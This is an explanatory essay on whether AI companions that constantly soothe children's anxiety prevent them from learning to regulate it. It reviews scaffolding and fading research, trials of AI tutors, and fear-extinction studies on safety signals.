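# Scaffolding, fading and AI companions: does constant soothing stop children learning to regulate anxiety?

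## What do scaffolding, fading and co-regulation mean?

In developmental psychology, scaffolding is help that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone, adjusted to what they can do. Psychologists first used the word for adults helping small children with puzzles and first words. They later applied it to managing feelings, since young children also need other people to calm them down. Scaffolding is meant to be temporary, and critics of AI companions base their worry on this. They argue that if a chatbot relieves a child's anxiety every time, the child gets no practice and never learns to calm down alone. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) are among those who apply this reasoning to AI.

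Suppose an eleven-year-old girl lies awake the night before a maths test and messages a chatbot on her phone that she is going to fail. It immediately sends a kind reply, reminds her that she has studied, and guides her through slow breathing. Twenty minutes later she is asleep.

The chatbot is an AI companion, meaning a conversational AI that someone uses for company or emotional support, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. The easing of her fear is an example of emotion regulation, which means changing which emotions one has, how strong they are, how long they last or how one shows them. If her father had sat on her bed and talked to her until she calmed down, that would have been co-regulation, in which a child and another person regulate the child's emotion together. Unaided regulation is what she can do with the same fear when no helper, human or machine, is present. How calm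 she is with the phone in her hand doesn't show how well she can do this. Finding out requires a withdrawal test, which means removing the helper and measuring what the child can do without it.

Clinicians who treat anxiety use two other terms that fit the scene. Accommodation means the changes parents make to their own behaviour to spare a child anxiety, such as reassuring her for the tenth time or letting her stay home on the day of the test. The phone on the pillow could become a safety signal, which is a cue that leads a frightened person to expect that the feared outcome will not happen while the cue is present.

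### Together first, then alone

The idea that children first do with others what they later do alone comes mainly from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934. He called this change internalisation. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, Vygotsky (1978) explained it using the example of pointing. A baby reaches for an object too far away and grasps at the air. The mother takes the movement as a request and comes to help. The child only later understands the movement as pointing and uses it to direct a person. Vygotsky generalised from such cases that every function in a child's cultural development appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. The functions he named were attention, memory and the forming of concepts, but not fear.

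Vygotsky added that the turn inward takes a long time, and that for many functions it never happens and the external stage is the final one. A person who ties a knot as a reminder, for example, may go on tying knots for life. His theory therefore doesn't guarantee that whatever a child does with help will eventually become internal, so a critic of AI companions has to show separately that calming down should become internal.

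His second idea concerns what a child is ready to learn. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated in 2017), Vygotsky imagined two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems two years above that level and the other only half a year above it. The zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. Vygotsky expected the child to later do alone what now lies in that zone. If the girl can settle when her father asks what worked last time, but cannot settle by herself, then settling before a test is in her zone.

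Vygotsky also described help that did harm. Special schools had noticed that children with intellectual disabilities were weak at abstract thought, so they taught them only through visual aids. He said this accustomed the pupils to visual thinking and stifled what abstract thinking they had. He gave no figures, so the example is weak evidence about those schools. But the worry about AI companions is similar, that help can fit a child's weakness so closely that the weakness remains.

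### A tutor, a child and twenty-one blocks

Neither Vygotsky nor his colleague Luria used the word scaffolding, as Stone (1998) points out in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) gave the idea its first extended treatment in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, and Cazden was the first to link it explicitly to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, in 1979. Wood and his colleagues watched a tutor teach thirty children aged 3, 4 and 5 to fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, gave verbal help first, and stepped in further only when words were not enough. She chose her next step according to whether the child had just succeeded or failed.

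From these sessions they drew six functions of a tutor:

- winning the child's interest in the task
- cutting the task down to a size the child can manage
- keeping the child pointed at the goal
- marking the features that matter
- controlling frustration
- demonstrating a good solution

Stone explains that the tutor's real aim was to help the child understand how to build a pyramid, not to get one finished, so the child should need less and less help with the same task over time. In a passage that Maybin, Mercer and Stierer (1992) quote in *"Scaffolding" Learning in the Classroom*, Bruner called the tutor "a vicarious form of consciousness" that serves until learners can control their own action.

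Controlling frustration is an odd item on the list when the subject is anxiety. A tutor can do all the soothing while a child builds a pyramid from blocks, and the child still practises building. When a child is anxious at bedtime before a test, calming down is itself the task, so a helper who does all the soothing does the part the child was supposed to learn.

The later review *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010) identifies three features of scaffolding: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. Contingency means giving more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. Fading means reducing help over time as the learner becomes more able. Transfer of responsibility, the goal of scaffolding, means that the learner takes over the task. Contingency and fading are easy to confuse, but help can be contingent without fading. A father who says more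 on bad nights and less on good ones is giving contingent help, but he is fading it only if he also says less overall as the year goes on.

Parents seem to fade their help without being taught to. Stone describes a study in which Hodapp, Goldfield and Boyatzis followed 17 mothers as they played games with their babies each month, from 8 to 16 months of age. Early on, the mothers held out their hands to show they were ready for the ball, and they did so less as the babies mastered the game. It would take experiments to show whether fading teaches anything, because these mothers may simply have stopped helping babies who had already learned.

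Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, treats fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls support that stays in place distributed intelligence, meaning that the ability lies in the person and the tool together. He did not mean this as a criticism. People do many things with computers that they could not do without them, and nobody plans to take the computers away. A defender of permanent AI companions could argue that it is just as reasonable for a child to rely partly on a device for calming down as for long division. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the child will have to manage without the device, and on how badly it goes when she does.

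### From puzzles to feelings

Developmental psychologists, among them Claire Kopp, Alan Sroufe and Ross Thompson, also described emotion regulation as passing from other people to the child. *Emotional Regulation and Emotional Development* (Thompson, 1991) counted outside help as part of emotion regulation from the start. Babies can suck their fingers, look away or rock, but none of this does much when distress is high or its cause persists, so an adult has to step in. By one or two months, babies already quieten when they hear or see the adult coming, before being picked up. Emotion researchers had adopted the term "scaffolding" by 2022, when *Conceptualizing Emotion Regulation and Coregulation as Family-Level Phenomena* (Paley and Hajal, 2022) defined co-regulation as the external regulation or "scaffolding" that caregivers provide.

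Thompson's review already came close to the worry about practice. In face-to-face play, parents keep a baby excited without overwhelming the baby, and he saw reason to think this builds tolerance for strong arousal in other situations. He also noted that adults control many of children's opportunities to experience strong emotion and learn to cope with it. On this view, an adult who removed all of those opportunities would prevent some of that learning.

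But Thompson also suggested in the same review that caregivers who respond quickly may help a baby's own efforts to calm down, by keeping distress at a level where those efforts can work. He cited a toddler whom researchers overheard saying during a brief separation, "Mommy will come back. She said she would ..." The child had turned the mother's reassurance into self-talk, which is internalisation as Vygotsky described it, and no one had to ration the comfort first. This one case is only an illustration, but it shows that reassurance and learning are not opposites by definition.

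### What a child of 4 and one of 15 still have to learn

Part of the development of emotion regulation depends little on practice. Thompson linked early gains to the maturing of simple inhibitory centres in the brain at two to four months, and then of frontal regions that let an infant hold back a first reaction at around nine or ten months. This maturation continues well into childhood. Language also contributes. Children talk about feelings much more after 18 months, and before three and a half they can say which situations make people happy, sad, angry or afraid.

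A 4-year-old has only a few ways to regulate her emotions. She can cover her eyes or ears, ignore what is upsetting her, walk away, tell herself something reassuring, or go to an adult she trusts. Most of these change the situation or shut it out, which fits how preschoolers understand emotion, as part of events and behaviour. Going to an adult is a normal regulation strategy at this age.

During the school years, children also learn mental strategies, such as thinking of something happy, distracting themselves on purpose, or reinterpreting what is happening ("it's just a story"). *Development of motivational self-regulation in childhood* (Trautner and Pinquart, 2025) gives tentative ages for some related skills, including telling oneself "You can do it!" at about 6 to 8 years and breaking a daunting task into small pieces at about 8 to 10. The paper is about motivation, not fear, so these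 ages are only a rough guide here. Still, the eleven-year-old girl probably knows several strategies she could try.

A child who knows these strategies may still be unable to use them when anxious at night. In most of the research Thompson reviewed, children said what they would do in made-up stories. When Harris and Lipian interviewed ten-year-olds in hospital with acute conditions, the children suggested a poorer set of strategies than healthy ten-year-olds did. The researchers concluded that strong negative emotion had flooded the children's thinking. Thompson allowed that the children in hospital might instead have had a more realistic sense of how little would help.

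By adolescence, children know their reactions well enough to have their own ways of managing them, so their parents' role changes. Paley and Hajal describe a shift from soothing in the moment to coaching beforehand and talking things over afterwards, partly because much of what upsets older children happens at school or among friends, where no parent is present.

So the worry about lost practice means something different at each age. A 4-year-old usually needs someone to soothe her, and the question is whether she also learns methods for calming herself. A 15-year-old mostly has those methods but still has to learn to choose among them and use them effectively under pressure, by herself. A helper who always steps in before she tries could plausibly deprive her of that practice.

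### The practice argument

The practice argument is the claim that an AI which always relieves a child's anxiety blocks internalisation by removing practice. It has four steps:

1. Children learn to regulate emotion by doing it.
2. Help teaches only if it leaves the child something to do and the helper later withdraws it.
3. The AI relieves the anxiety every time.
4. Nothing else in the child's life supplies the missing practice.

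If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, but some are less secure than others. Children plausibly learn regulation by doing it, but the argument works only if brain maturation, language and overheard advice cannot replace that practice. The scaffolding literature seems to support the claim about help, but Pea made fading part of the definition of scaffolding, and a definition cannot show that help which stays in place fails to teach. "Every time" is a factual claim about products and children's habits, and it does not fit a girl who writes to the chatbot only on her worst nights.

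The claim that nothing else gives the girl practice in regulating anxiety seems the most open to challenge. She has to sit the test, presumably without her phone, and must deal with any fear she feels in the exam room herself. Quarrels with friends and bad moments in class also give her practice, unless she has her phone with her then too.

The argument that constant soothing stops children learning to regulate anxiety can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, the helper must gradually withdraw help, so a companion that gives a child the same full comfort in June as in January is failing her, whatever else happens in her life. On the weak reading, a child needs some episodes of regulating her anxiety without help, and it matters little where she gets them. Suppose a girl has twenty anxious moments in a month and takes eight of them to a chatbot, with the same result each time. On the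 strong reading something has already gone wrong, but on the weak reading she can learn from the other twelve, and trouble starts only as the chatbot's share approaches twenty.

The weak reading also tacitly assumes that coping in one place carries over to another. Vygotsky reviewed experiments by Woodworth and Thorndike in which adults who had learned to judge short lines could not judge long ones. Judging lines is very different from managing fear, and Vygotsky did not share Thorndike's view that the mind is a bundle of separate habits. But if regulation were even nearly that specific, the girl might learn to stay calm in exam rooms and still be unable to fall asleep alone.

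Researchers could distinguish between the two readings with a withdrawal test. They would give two groups of children the same number of nights without any helper. On the remaining nights, one group would get constant comfort and the other would get comfort that shrinks as they improve. The researchers would then take the helper away from both groups. If the strong reading is right, the children who had constant comfort should cope worse, and a companion would need to be built that responds differently as the child grows more able. If only the weak reading is right, the two groups should cope equally well, and it may be enough to leave the phone in the kitchen on some nights.

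## Does help have to be withdrawn for a child to learn?

Education researchers have run experiments much like this one, using puzzles and schoolwork instead of fear. They vary how a tutor or a computer helps, take the help away, and measure what learners can do alone. The results bear on the second step of the practice argument, that help teaches only if it leaves the child something to do and the helper later withdraws it. That step combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. Help may have to fade over time, or at least be contingent on how the learner is doing. Or the learner may only have to do the work, whatever the helper's schedule.

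### Eight children in each group

In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton compared contingent help, in which the tutor gives more help after a failure and less after a success, with three other ways of teaching. They taught 32 young children a difficult construction task with wooden blocks, eight children to each method. One of the other groups saw demonstrations, another got only spoken instruction, and with the third the tutor switched between the two. When the children later tried the task alone, the contingent group did far better than the rest.

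Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, puts the advantage at 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. At 3.25, the average child in the contingent group would outscore more than 999 in every 1,000 children taught another way. Effects in education are rarely close to this large. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a median of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials. With eight children to a group, a few unusually keen ones can also produce a large gap by themselves. Textbooks and teacher-training courses adopted the rule anyway, and for some 45 years nobody reported a direct replication.

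Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the 1978 experiment with 285 three-year-olds. They registered their plans in advance, randomly assigned each child to one of the same four methods, and scored each child's result, efficiency and autonomy on the task. The contingent group did no better than the others. Tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, so careless tutoring is unlikely to explain this.

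According to Hendrick, three of the four groups performed much like their counterparts in 1978. Only the contingent group differed. The eight children in the 1978 contingent group had made far more attempts at the task, and he suspects they were more motivated or confident. Their extra attempts would fit the idea that children learn by doing, but nobody can now tell whether the tutor's method made them try more or whether they would have done so anyway.

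Smit offered Hendrick another explanation, based on age. The older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones, the children's language varied widely, and many lost attention. A child who can't yet stay focused on a task with an adult may gain little from well-adjusted help. David Wood told Smit that young children's surroundings have changed a lot since his experiment, though he still thought preschoolers could learn the task. Wood's explanation is hard to test unless someone specifies what changed and why it matters.

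The null result is evidence against only one rule for giving help, tested with one puzzle at one age. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says scaffolding may still work but depends on timing and dosage, which a simple rule cannot settle. Wood had already come to doubt that anyone can say in advance how long to let a learner struggle before helping. The experiment also had no untaught group, so it could not test whether help is useful at all. With about 71 children in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit of contingent help.

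The demonstration group is the most relevant one for the practice argument. A tutor who follows the contingent rule steps back as the child improves, which is fading on a small scale, while a tutor in the demonstration group keeps demonstrating regardless of how the child is doing. Yet children from both groups later did about equally well alone. If the strong reading were right and the helper had to withdraw help gradually, the children who were given demonstrations should have done worse.

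### Software that keeps helping

Researchers can study fading more directly in software, because its designer decides whether to reduce the hints and prompts over time. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies of software that supports students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, from secondary school upward. The support improved learning by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Support that never faded had larger effects than support that faded on a fixed schedule, and whether support faded accounted for 30% of the variation in outcomes.

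Their full analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), covered 144 experiments with 333 outcomes and also included primary schools. The average effect was 0.46, and it did not depend on whether the support changed as students went along or on what rule governed the change. This larger set of studies therefore gave no sign that fading helps or that fixed fading does harm.

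Withdrawing help on a fixed schedule could go wrong, because it takes help from students who are still lost as well as those who are ready. *Fading distributed scaffolds* describes paper science journals whose later pages gave pupils less structure in the prompts and data tables. A printed journal reduces help for every pupil at the same point, and its designers can only guess from past classes what most pupils will be able to do by then.

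Both of Belland's analyses compare results across different studies, and designers who chose to fade support may have taught harder material or different students. A fair test would randomly assign students to use the same software with or without fading. The averages also combine many kinds of test, while the practice argument is about what learners can do once the software is off. Still, if fading were essential to learning, support without it should have been visibly less effective across the 144 experiments, and it was not.

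### Answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did switch the software off in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They studied nearly a thousand pupils in the ninth to eleventh grades at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

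The researchers randomly varied what help pupils had during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third set had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give step-by-step hints rather than the answer. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

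| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. Yet the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought the tool had improved their exam scores. A child's impression that a chatbot has taught her something is therefore poor evidence that it has.

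The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as hints. GPT Base often got the maths wrong, and when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent it most often, it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers concluded that most of the harm came from pupils using the chatbot as a crutch, rather than from learning its mistakes. Pupils did not do clearly worse on exam problems where GPT Base had tended to get the logic of the matching practice problem wrong, though its arithmetic errors may have lowered their scores slightly.

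GPT Tutor was told to give hints but had no instruction to reduce them over the weeks. It avoided the harm without fading because it left pupils something to work out. Although their practice scores were far better, it taught them no more than a textbook did.

### What later trials found

The Turkish result was unusually bad. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments that compared students with and without AI on later unaided tests, and the Turkish pupils with GPT Base had the largest loss. On average, the AI groups scored 0.19 standard deviations higher. In Sierra Leone, a trial tested Guided Learning, a Google chatbot feature, in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade maths classes, and the classes that used it gained 0.26 standard deviations.

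One of the pooled trials suggests that easy help doesn't always do damage. In it, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 took ten programming sessions, and some of them had an AI that helped write the code. The AI group did much better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, and about as well as the other group on an unaided test straight afterwards. The AI group seems to have lost nothing by having so much done for them, though a sample of 69 is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

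Six experiments randomly assigned learners to use the same AI tool in different ways, for instance by making them take notes or having the tool withhold answers. In four of the six, learners pushed to do more of the thinking scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no benefit. At a university in Munich, students learned no more from a tutor designed to scaffold programming than from plain ChatGPT. In Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their marks.

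Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured how often people gave up as well as how often they got problems wrong. In the second of their three experiments, 585 adults worked on fractions, about half of them with an AI assistant that they lost without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these last problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. The assistant already had every solution, so its mistakes can't explain the gap. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people without AI.

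People chose whether to ask for answers or hints, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomised groups. Those who asked for answers may have been less patient to begin with, although they had done about as well as everyone else on three easy problems at the start. The test also came minutes after the help ended, and the loss might have worn off by the next day.

Evidence from ordinary schooling points the same way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from an online maths platform to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are hard to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. The fall was 27% for college students and 9% for middle-school students,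 with no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are about ten or eleven. On supervised college placement tests, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, although the margin of error runs from almost no fall to a fall of 44%. The researchers could not see who had used AI, so they inferred its use from the pattern of results.

In China, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary students over 30 months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that after students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Using the same data, Contractor and Reyes found that the drop in exam scores was mainly among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long over it as other students scored the same as them. This was not a randomised trial, and fast finishers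 may differ from slow ones in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if students learned less because they did less of the work themselves.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI trained for teaching, with 165 maths pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The human tutors who worked with the AI praised its questions for making pupils think. The trial compared the AI with human tutors and, as Contractor and Reyes note, with pre-written hints, but not with pupils working unaided, so it cannot show what tutoring adds to working alone. It does suggest that a machine can leave work to the learner about as well as a person can.

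### Why the same chatbot can teach or not

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and apparently a week later too. About seven of them, judging by the reported shares, had the AI write the essay for them. Graders rated those essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When the same seven or so students wrote unaided a week later, they scored slightly below the group without AI. This is too small a sample to prove much, but the pattern fits a simple model that the two economists built.

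In the model, a student decides how hard to work at reading and at writing. In simplified notation, her effort at reading is

effort = c × (k + s × q) × t

Here k is how much the student values knowing the topic, q is how much she values handing in a good essay, and s is how far her knowledge shows in the essay. A unit of reading teaches her t, and c is larger when effort comes easily to her. A chatbot that explains hard passages raises t, so she learns more from each page and has reason to read more. If the chatbot writes the essay instead, q drops out, because her own work no longer improves what she hands in. She then reads only as much as curiosity or a coming test makes worthwhile. A student who uses the chatbot both ways may learn more or less than she would without it.

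In the model, learning depends on whether help makes the learner's own effort more useful or makes it pointless. The model has no term for fading, and a tool could have either effect at any point in its use.

### Which claim holds up

The claim that help must fade has little support in this research. Software that never faded its help taught as well as software that did, and GPT Tutor avoided the losses seen with GPT Base without fading. Contingency looked essential in 1978 but made no detectable difference when Smit and colleagues tested it properly, though they tested only three-year-olds. The claim that the learner must do the work has the strongest support, from the Turkish exams, the fraction problems and the Chinese homework.

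Even that claim is a little too strong. The young programmers lost nothing measurable, and undergraduates who had AI do some of their writing but also asked it to explain things still did better on the first test than students without AI. Learners apparently need to do a fair share, but not all, of whatever they will later have to do alone.

Help can teach if it leaves the child something to do, but nobody has shown that the helper must then withdraw it, so the second step of the practice argument should drop that requirement. This weakens the strong reading of the argument but barely affects the weak one, that a child needs some practice without help. Everyone in these studies had other lessons and tests to complete without the tool, so none of the studies covered the case critics of AI companions have in mind, a learner who never has to work alone.

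### Why fear may not behave like algebra

It is harder to tell who has done the work with the eleven-year-old and her test than with a maths problem, where someone has to write the steps. She noticed that she was afraid and asked for help. The chatbot chose slow breathing and set the pace, and she did the breathing. This help looks more like a hint than an answer, and she might use slow breathing by herself next time. But she also has to learn to choose what to do, and the chatbot did that for her. If it had only told her that she was sure to pass, she would have had almost nothing to do.

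Fear can fade by itself, whereas a fractions problem stays unsolved until someone works on it. A frightened child may calm down in twenty minutes with or without a chatbot, so if she is asleep by ten, that does not show that the chatbot helped, let alone that she learned anything from it. In maths, researchers can at least mark the practice and the exam on the same scale.

A child who has learned to breathe slowly also has to remember to do it while frightened. Pupils in an algebra exam may be nervous, but the exam tests only their algebra. Fear may stop the child from remembering the method, as it perhaps did for Harris and Lipian's ten-year-olds in hospital, so teaching it to her while she is calm might not be enough. Practising it when afraid and gradually being left to do more of it herself could matter more than they would in learning algebra.

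The economists' model gives a further reason for worry, if it applies to feelings at all. The night before a test, a child surely wants immediate relief much more than the skill of calming herself. If her phone provides that relief whether or not she tries to calm herself, she loses most of her reason to try. A pupil who uses a chatbot for schoolwork at least has some reason to learn, because she knows an exam is coming. The adults who skipped fraction problems after losing their AI showed a mild version of the same problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers made unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can manage. Their experiments did not test either explanation directly, but both could apply to a child who is used to instant comfort.

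Finally, a helper's presence can change what a child learns from being afraid, whereas a tutor's presence does not change the answer to a fraction problem. A girl who gets through a bad night with her phone beside her may conclude that there was nothing to fear, or that the phone kept her safe. The second belief will not help her at a school camp that bans phones.

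## How could constant reassurance keep a child anxious?

Clinicians who treat anxiety worried about that second belief long before chatbots existed. Their explanation starts with the relief that reassurance brings. Suppose the eleven-year-old girl is afraid before every test and writes to the chatbot each time. Its reply makes her feel better within minutes, and the relief rewards her for writing, so she is more likely to do it again.

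*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (2024) describes an experiment on this kind of reward. Seventy-two people learned to press the space bar to avoid something unpleasant, and an aqua square appeared on the screen whenever they succeeded. The researchers then showed them two new patterns that had never come with anything unpleasant. Pressing produced the square for one pattern and nothing for the other. People pressed more for the pattern that produced the square, so a sign of safety was enough to keep them pressing.

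Writing to the chatbot right away also keeps the girl from finding out whether her fear would have passed on its own. The more she credits the chatbot for her calm, the less willing she will be to try a night without it.

She may have two fears, one of failing the test and one of lying awake all night, unable to stop worrying. She will find out whether she failed when she gets her mark, whatever the chatbot told her, but she has to go a night without messaging it to find out whether she can settle by herself.

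### A rule for how fear fades

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for learning from surprise. Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995), in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, called it the most influential theory of associative learning to come out of animal research in 25 years. Applied to fear, it reads:

change in fear = learning rate × (outcome − sum of expectations)

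The outcome is 1 if the feared event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each cue present, such as the dark bedroom or the phone, has an expectation attached to it, which is positive if the cue warns of the event and negative if the cue is a safety signal. The child's overall expectation is the sum of these, and she learns only to the extent that the outcome differs from it. The learning rate is how much of that difference she learns each time.

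Suppose the girl's fear of a sleepless night starts at 1.0, her learning rate is 0.25, and she always does fall asleep. On her first night alone she expects 1.0 and the outcome is 0, so her fear changes by 0.25 × (0 − 1.0) = −0.25 and falls to 0.75. She is less surprised on the second night, so her fear falls by less, to 0.56. After five nights it is about 0.24.

If she now has a companion that cancels the fear completely, with a value of −1.0, her expectations add up to zero. Nothing bad happens, as she expected, so her fear changes by 0.25 × (0 − 0) = 0. After five calm nights with the companion, her fear on the sixth night, without it, is still 1.0.

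If the companion cancels half of her fear, with a value of −0.5, she still expects 0.5 on the first night, so she has something to learn. But what she learns changes the value of every cue present. If she learns about both at the same rate, each value falls by 0.125. Her own fear drops to 0.875, and the companion's value drops to −0.625, which makes it a stronger safety signal. This continues until the two cancel out, with her fear at 0.75 and the companion at −0.75. She has lost a quarter of her fear, and more nights with the companion won't reduce it further.

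| Nights so far | Fear when alone, after nights with no companion | After nights with a companion at −1.0 | After nights with a companion at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

A real child would probably have some nights of each kind. Suppose the girl with twenty anxious moments in a month brings eight of them to a companion that cancels her fear completely. If those eight teach her nothing and undo nothing, the other twelve still bring her fear down to about 0.03. If she brings nineteen to the companion and faces one alone, her fear falls only to 0.75. Under this formula, constant comfort does harm mainly by using up nearly all the chances to practise, which is the weak reading of the practice argument.

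### Where the formula goes wrong

That calculation depends on a correction to the original formula. After a few nights alone, the girl's fear is below 1.0, so adding a companion at −1.0 brings the total below zero. This would mean she expects something better than nothing bad happening, which makes little sense. Under the original formula, an uneventful night would be worse than she expected, so her fear would rise a little and the companion would lose some of its calming effect.

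Experiments contradict this. When researchers repeatedly presented a safety signal by itself, it stayed as strong as one they had not presented. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) therefore prevents the expected outcome from falling below zero. In this version of the model, the soothed nights don't undo anything.

Fear that has faded can also return after a delay, in a new place, or after another bad experience. The simplest version of the formula cannot explain this, because in it, fading erases the fear. Paskewitz and colleagues can explain much of it by counting the surroundings as a cue. In their simulations, the place where fear fades also becomes a safety signal and, like the companion, preserves some of the fear. By this reasoning, a girl who has only calmed down in her own bed may be afraid at a school camp even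 if she has never used a chatbot. Practice in several places helps, in animal experiments and in the treatment of anxious people.

The worked example also assumes that the girl treats the phone as a separate cue, that she learns about it as fast as about the night, and that her bad nights are all similar. Nobody has measured any of this for a child with a chatbot, and while the figures show how comfort could block learning, they can't be used to predict how much it will.

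### Experiments with people

Psychologists call the fading of fear "extinction", and the blocking of it by a safety signal "protection from extinction". Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) produced this blocking effect in human volunteers in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*. They taught people to fear a cue by following it with electric shocks, and to avoid the shock by pressing a button. Next they showed the cue without shocks, and let only one of two groups use the button. Then they took the button away and showed the cue again. People who had gone without the button had lost much of their fear, but those who had been allowed it still expected a shock and still had a strong sweat response.

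This experiment measured people's fear after the helper was taken away, and those who had had it constantly did worse. The button was also very easy to use, as a chatbot is. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* reports that people keep taking low-effort precautions of this kind even after their fear has faded. Carrying anxiety pills everywhere is an everyday example.

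An earlier study by the same laboratory fits the formula less well. Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty (2000), in *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*, showed people a feared cue without shocks, together with a safety signal. Fear came back when the cue later appeared alone, as the formula predicts. But in a second experiment they paired the feared cue with another cue that also warned of shock, and fear still came back. The formula implies that two warnings followed by no shock should have surprised people more and so taught them more.

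*Absence of Differential Protection From Extinction in Human Causal Learning* (George, Haddon and Griffiths, 2024) tested the same prediction in five experiments without shocks. Volunteers read the food diary of an invented patient, Mrs X, and predicted her allergic reactions. Foods that had once made her ill later appeared in harmless meals, either with another food that still looked dangerous or with one that had already proved safe. According to the formula, volunteers should have become more confident that foods from the first kind of meal were safe, but they did not in any of the five experiments.

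One explanation is that people treat two things together as a new thing, so what they learn about the pair carries over poorly to either one alone. If fear works like this, the phone's constant presence when the girl practises may matter more than how soothing it is. However, predicting a stranger's allergies is very different from lying awake afraid. Under either explanation, Lovibond and colleagues recommend practising in conditions as close as possible to those in which the person will later have to cope.

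### A promise of safety and a reminder of support

If every comforting presence worked like Lovibond's button, a photograph of someone's mother should also block extinction. Hornstein, Fanselow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Images of social support reminders, but not learned safety signals*, with two experiments of 32 young adults each. Participants learned that a coloured square meant no shock was coming, and sent in a photograph of the person who gave them most support in daily life. The researchers taught them to fear pictures of two ordinary objects, then showed them each picture without shocks, one beside the square and the other beside the photograph.

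Both the square and the photograph calmed people while they were on the screen. Once the researchers removed them, the sweat response returned for the object that had appeared with the square, but not for the one that had appeared with the photograph. The results were similar a day later, even after three unannounced shocks. In an earlier experiment, *A Unique Safety Signal* (2018), photographs of strangers did not have this benefit.

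Hornstein and colleagues suggest that people learned from the square that no shock would come, while the photograph made a shock seem easier to bear. Someone who still expects a shock can be surprised when none comes. In the second experiment, people expected shocks slightly more beside the photograph than for an object that had never been paired with a shock, but the difference was only about half a point on a scale of 0 to 10. They also kept saying they expected shocks in the later tests, whichever image they had seen. So the photograph changed how their bodies reacted more than what they believed, and the proposed explanation needs a stronger test.

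*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) also distinguishes between ruling out a threat and making it less severe. People who could rule out the threat completely did not lose their fear in either of two experiments. When people could only make the threat less severe, some lost their fear and others didn't.

The chatbot's answers may therefore matter as much as how often the girl asks. "You will definitely pass" is a promise of safety, like the coloured square. "If it goes badly, you can talk to your teacher, and you've got through bad marks before" admits that she could fail but makes failure seem less terrible. On this evidence, the second kind of comfort is less likely to stop her learning. No one has yet tested whether a chatbot's words work like a photograph of a loved person, a photograph of a stranger, or the square.

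### The dispute over safety behaviours

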